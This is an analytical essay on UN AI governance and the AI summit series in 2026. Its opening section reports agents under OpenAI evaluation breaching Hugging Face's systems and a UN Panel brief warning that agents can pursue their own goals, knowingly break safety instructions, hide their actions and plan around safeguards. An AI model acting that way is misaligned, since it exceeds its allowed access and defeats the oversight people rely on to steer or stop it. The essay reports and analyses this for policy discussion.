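In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the Assembly's high-level week. The Panel had pointed out in July that the resolution explicitly allows such briefs in addition to the annual report. This one appeared within months of the incident, which is closer to the "early-warning system" that Guterres had promised.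 However, faster publication means less checking. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had noted in June that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), was capable of pursuing it, and operated in an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

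The immediate lesson the Panel drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a problem organisations already know how to fix. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If they do, better security around the agents may not be enough, because more capable agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation and medicine as models, but warned that these might also need adapting.

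The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This is reasonable, since one incident can show that the three conditions can coincide but not how often they will. People stopped the agents this time. The Panel argued that this gives no assurance about more capable agents, and it based that argument more on the wider research it reviewed than on the incident.

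### Criticism of the Panel's independence and its definition of AI

Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI for the Group of 77 and China, argues that a scientific panel has to satisfy both governments and scientists. Governments use findings that respond to their priorities, while scientists need the freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels give governments a formal part in choosing questions and reviewing drafts. The climate panel's assessments take six to seven years, and the biodiversity panel's take about three. The AI Panel works much faster and has more freedom, but it has less time for review, and governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in. The Panel has promised to consider the Dialogue's outcomes and to take on new tasks from member states, which could make its work more useful to governments but could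 also give them more control over its agenda.

Tucker and colleagues are more worried about influence that outsiders cannot see. The public cannot read the interests that members declare to the UN. The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but did not disclose the amounts or any conditions. Its secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the Panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have a conflict of interest. They also want donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money supports a particular report.

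Neither governments nor the UN Secretariat can approve or amend the Panel's findings, which addresses Tucker and colleagues' question about whether governments can filter them. UN staff helped with drafting, but they answered to the Panel on matters of content. Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own models and then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is fair for some of the cybersecurity findings, which draw on Anthropic's accounts of its own model. It is less fair for the doubling of task length, which comes from the independent evaluator METR.

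The dispute over donors grew in September, four days after the Panel released its brief, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties would not prove that anyone altered a finding, and the brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But as long as the members' declarations remain private, outsiders can do little to confirm or dismiss the allegation.

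In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023. The European Union's AI Act kept the idea that someone designs a system to operate with some autonomy, but the Panel wrote of "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". This wording doesn't mention the people who build the machines or choose their purpose. Salvaggio fears that policymakers will copy it and overlook the companies responsible.

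Definitions do spread this way, as the EU's borrowing from the OECD shows. But the Panel's sentence is an introduction for general readers, not a draft for a law. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel attributes the main harms of AI-driven persuasion to "design and deployment decisions", a passage Salvaggio quotes with approval. It also describes at length how much power a few companies hold. The omission is real and easy to correct, but across the report as a whole the Panel does not hide who makes AI.

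### Two days in Geneva

The Panel presented its findings at the first full Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after publishing them. Delegates therefore had little time to study the evidence. The UN's page for the report offered the full text only in English and French, and the executive summary in all six official UN languages.

Accounts of the meeting's size differ. The United Nations' *FAQ* puts attendance at over 3,000, with 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and six heads of state or government. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. It cites the same UN page, so the UN has probably revised its count. A third figure, about 1,500, may come from the 1,532 written submissions the UN received beforehand. The UN's overview does not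 name the 163 delegations, and it is unclear whether the United States was among them.

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters: opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. A government and a representative of another group, such as companies or civil society, jointly chaired each discussion. More than 1,000 organisations took part, and 59 side events accompanied the official programme.

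An EJIL: Talk! analysis of governments' written statements found the clearest agreement on access to AI. Governments wanted AI technology to be available everywhere and wanted the capacity to set conditions on its use. Recent events had given them a practical reason, since a country that depends on foreign models can lose them through a decision in which it has no say. In June, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues.

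The statements differed on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The split did not simply follow national wealth, since Japan was among those that left the subject out and Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February, was among those that raised it. A government that left human rights out of a short statement did not necessarily oppose them. EJIL: Talk! found even less on where states might work together to stop AI development from threatening peace or security.

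The co-chairs' summary presents more agreement, listing four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in infrastructure and skills, respect for human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation with the UN as a meeting place. The co-chairs could include human rights despite the split because no government had to approve the summary. The wording is also broad enough for a government to agree that rights matter without accepting that human rights law should govern AI.

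The meeting can be criticised for producing only more statements after two days of speeches. EJIL: Talk! warns that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and sees access to technology as the subject most likely to yield commitments. The UN replies that the Dialogue is deliberately not a negotiation, which lets every country take part on an equal footing, and that the first meeting was meant to lay a foundation. This is a fair defence of the format, particularly for small delegations that cannot follow several negotiations at once, but it does not show that the discussions changed any government's policy.

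Guterres also used the meeting to present a pledge on child safety and a network for cooperation on AI capacity-building. He pressed for a Global Fund for AI, ten months after promising consultations on one, so developing countries' main request still had no dedicated fund to support it. An online Partnerships Hub displayed more than 350 commitments and initiatives from governments, companies and other groups. These are voluntary, and the total gives little indication of how many are new or how many their sponsors will carry out.

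### Preparing for New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, because they must also seek the "common understandings" between governments. The Geneva statements provide little basis for such understandings on human rights.

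The Panel had about three months to produce its first report, and has ten between its preliminary report and the New York meeting. It also plans further briefs, and possible subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The Panel and the Dialogue still rely on donors. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry helped participants from developing countries attend the Geneva meeting, and the UN is still seeking contributions for New York.

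## How the UN bodies relate to the AI summits

Many of the same governments will meet in Geneva for the fifth AI summit seven weeks after the second Dialogue ends in New York. The summit series is almost two years older than the Panel and the Dialogue.

### Invitations, agendas and results

All 193 UN member states can take part in the Dialogue, whereas the host of a summit decides whom to invite. Britain gathered 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China but only three African countries, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that representatives from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists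 90 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Only 12 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group were among the 90.

The host also chooses each summit's subject. Britain concentrated on dangers from the most capable AI models. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes the 2025 Paris summit as a shift from safety towards investment and adoption. The United States and Britain still declined to sign the Paris declaration. India arranged its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, ranging from job skills to energy efficiency. The Dialogue's co-chairs have less freedom, because the Assembly wrote seven themes into resolution 79/325.

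The summits' most concrete result came from Seoul in May 2024, where the UK and South Korean governments secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to present plans for managing risk by the Paris summit. The commitments were unenforceable, but the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions have begun turning some of the practices into law. Some companies had written plans before Seoul, so the summit does not explain all of this progress. The Seoul commitments are still the best evidence from either series of meetings that a meeting without legal powers can influence AI developers.

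The New Delhi declaration requires much less of its endorsers. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful AI applications, and a network of scientific institutions, and they "recognize" a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks. All four are voluntary. In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without making any commitment.

Companies have a more direct role at the summits than at the Dialogue, since summit hosts can bargain with them for pledges. The heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the New Delhi summit. At the Dialogue, companies can speak, submit comments and register voluntary initiatives, but the 2027 consultations on "common understandings" are between governments.

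The UN bodies have a standing mandate, while each summit depends on a government volunteering to host it. Two products of the early summits have provided some continuity, the International AI Safety Report and a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network grew out of a commitment made in Seoul and does not include China. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

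In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from International Network of AI Safety Institutes to International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suits an American administration that wants to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The United States has therefore stayed in a technical network that came out of the summits, even though it voted against the UN Panel.

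### Should the two series complement each other?

Governments at the early summits expected to work alongside the UN. At Bletchley they resolved to cooperate through "existing international fora", and in Seoul they welcomed the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact and looked forward to the UN Advisory Body's report, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

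In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that several scientific assessments might work better than one, because any single one involves trade-offs. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work and blurs its purpose. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies keep to themselves. Carnegie wanted the UN to produce periodic reports with deep government involvement, as its climate panel does, while others did complementary work. The Assembly gave governments no such role in the AI Panel's reports, so the Panel's design is closer to that of the International AI Safety Report than Carnegie intended.

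UN officials, including Guterres at its launch, describe the Dialogue as a complement to other forums. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called it a "dialogue of dialogues" before the meeting, and that co-chair Rein Tammsaar promised synergies instead of duplication.

In 2026 the UN bodies and the AI summits shared people more than work. Guterres attended the New Delhi summit. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti gave the date of the next summit while in Geneva for the first Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the Panel or the Dialogue, although the Assembly had appointed the Panel's members a week earlier. It promises only "complementarity with existing international and other initiatives".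 Such complementarity means that the organisers don't obstruct each other, but it gives neither group a reason to follow up the other's results.

### A more permanent summit series

In January 2025, before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed making the summits less improvised. It warned that a growing number of AI meetings could draw political attention away from the series and that the series' focus could drift. It recommended keeping advanced AI at the centre and dividing participants into two tracks. In the first, a core group of leading AI countries would negotiate on the most capable systems, possibly with the main AI companies as observers. In the second, a wider group of countries would discuss AI in the public interest.

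The suggested core group had 15 countries and the EU. It included the United States and China but no country from Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues argued that a small group could reach agreement more easily and that poorer countries already had a voice in broader institutions. The efficiency argument is reasonable, but the group would have repeated at the summits the exclusion that led developing countries to seek a UN forum.

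Velasco and colleagues proposed a small core team that would stay in place from one summit to the next, while each host kept control of its own event and appointed other staff. Past, present and future hosts would plan together, and the core group would choose each host two years ahead. The proposal stopped well short of a permanent institution to avoid a "full-blown bureaucracy", because hosts had put more effort into summits they could shape themselves. It also recommended regular contact with the UN, including coordinated meeting schedules.

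Governments have since adopted something like the advance planning. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Switzerland was ready to host in 2027 and looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo. Governments have done less to adopt the focus on advanced AI. India's summit covered seven broad subjects, and Switzerland has chosen a theme of its own. Knowing the next two hosts keeps the series going, but does little to make one host follow up on what another began.

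### The UN as the main venue

Oweke argues for the UN on grounds of legitimacy, because no other forum gives every country a part in shaping the rules. He compares AI with international tax and debt, where developing countries are now using the UN to challenge arrangements that richer states and creditors dominated. He thinks joining early could spare them a similar struggle over AI.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, make a similar case in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But the effects of AI cross borders, and more than 150 countries have none of the computing hubs that AI work depends on. They expect rules written by small groups to reflect the interests of the few governments and companies that already lead.

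The first Dialogue supported the argument about inclusion, since far more countries sent delegations to Geneva than endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It gave less support to Oweke's further claim that the Dialogue stands out because it can lead to concrete outcomes, as the common understandings are not due until 2027. So far the summits have obtained more specific promises from AI developers than the UN has.

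Giving every state a seat also does not guarantee the cooperation of the most important one, the United States. It voted against the Panel's membership, but about a week later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which China also endorsed. The texts help explain why the United States responded differently. The declaration refers repeatedly to voluntary measures, national sovereignty and industry, and it created no standing body that could later criticise American companies.

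### Washington's case against both

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This time he named the UN Dialogue and accused it of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the summits' change of focus from safety to action and then impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic.

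Kratsios argued that AI governance had to be local because people's needs differ. He said that focusing on speculative risks would protect established companies from competition and leave developing countries behind, and that those countries lacked money and technical skill. He announced new financing programmes through several American agencies, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services. He also said that countries that bought American systems could run them on their own territory.

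His offer on capacity was more specific than the UN's proposed fund. The promise of independence looked weaker after the American export-control order cut off two Anthropic models in June. A country that owns a data centre can still lose access to a model that runs in it. Local rules also have limited reach over a developer abroad, which is one reason governments want to discuss AI together.

Companies acted on the Seoul commitments and no government gave up any authority, which contradicts Kratsios's claim that joint efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. Before the New Delhi summit, Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that he expected no treaties to emerge there, but thought the summits helped countries coordinate informally.

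### Two scientific reports with one chair in common

The UN bodies and the AI summits overlap most clearly in their scientific work. Like the Panel, the International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all civilian AI |
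| Experts | A writing team of more than 30 under Bengio, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints for three years |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Nominate candidates, vote on the list and comment at briefings |
| Support staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN staff |
| Timing in 2026 | February, before the New Delhi summit | July, before the Geneva Dialogue, and a brief in September |
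| Main audience | Policymakers, including leaders at the summits | UN member states |

Governments have little control over either text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but the writers decided what to do with their comments. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, still reviewed the report.

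The only stated plan for dividing the work came from the Safety Report. Bengio wrote that his team had narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, partly to complement the Panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which all fit the Panel's broader task. But the Panel did not give up the risks of advanced AI in return. Its first thematic brief was about loss of control, which has its own chapter in the Safety Report. The Safety Report also kept a chapter on jobs, which the Panel covers too.

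Having the same chair probably makes it easier for the two groups to coordinate. Bengio knows what each has finished, and the Panel could use the Safety Report's idea of an "evidence dilemma" instead of starting from scratch. But if both reports then reach the same conclusion, a minister may assume that two groups reached it independently when one had drawn on the other's work.

Bengio also has more influence over the Safety Report than over the Panel. He has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, and Mila, which he founded, provides part of the report's staff. On the Panel he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Maria Ressa. These checks make it unlikely that he could dictate the Panel's findings, but they matter less for its choice of subjects, which a co-chair's priorities can influence. The Panel could reduce the concern by stating which conclusions rest mainly on the Safety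 Report and which its members reached from other evidence.

A merger has been possible since early 2025, when the UK government said it would provide the Safety Report's secretariat until governments agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". It said talks under the Global Digital Compact would inform the choice. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute was still sharing the secretariat role with Mila. Moving the Safety Report to the UN would save effort and give it a wider membership, but could make it less focused. Keeping the reports separate would also protect the Safety Report if the Assembly reconsiders the Panel at the high-level review.

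### Geneva in 2027 and the channel between Washington and Beijing

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The published plan gives these equal weight, although Oweke had seen early signs that Switzerland would return the series to safety and security. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, which include preliminary events open to companies, researchers and civil society.

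According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), sponsors will have no influence over the agenda of the main event, which will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. That is many times the UN Secretariat's initial, partial estimate of the annual cost of its two AI bodies. Switzerland does not want a strong global regulator. Two days after addressing the first Dialogue, Rösti said international AI governance was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

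Camelli and de Mooij have the most developed proposal for coordination. They want governments to negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" over the first two Dialogues. One of its six annexes would map the existing institutions and compare three ways of coordinating them: a council, a mechanism linking agencies, or an observatory. This annex is easier to accept than most of the others because comparing options commits no one to a new body. The full roadmap goes far beyond what the Assembly asked of the Dialogue. A simpler step would be to coordinate the calendars, as Velasco and colleagues suggested. As scheduled, delegations must travel to New York in May 2027 and to Geneva in June.

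China supports the UN bodies but has also been building its own venue. It holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai each year, and at the 2025 conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. An organisation based in China would give Beijing more say over the agenda than it has at the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (July 2026), a briefing for a policy discussion, described the two powers as moving further apart.

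Two months later, the United States and China agreed to discuss AI outside both the UN and the summits. The United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

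The talks show that the US government's objection to global governance does not cover every international discussion of AI risk. Two governments can share a warning about an incident faster than 193 can, and these two have authority over most of the leading developers. The other 191 UN members take no part in the talks, although an AI failure could affect them too.
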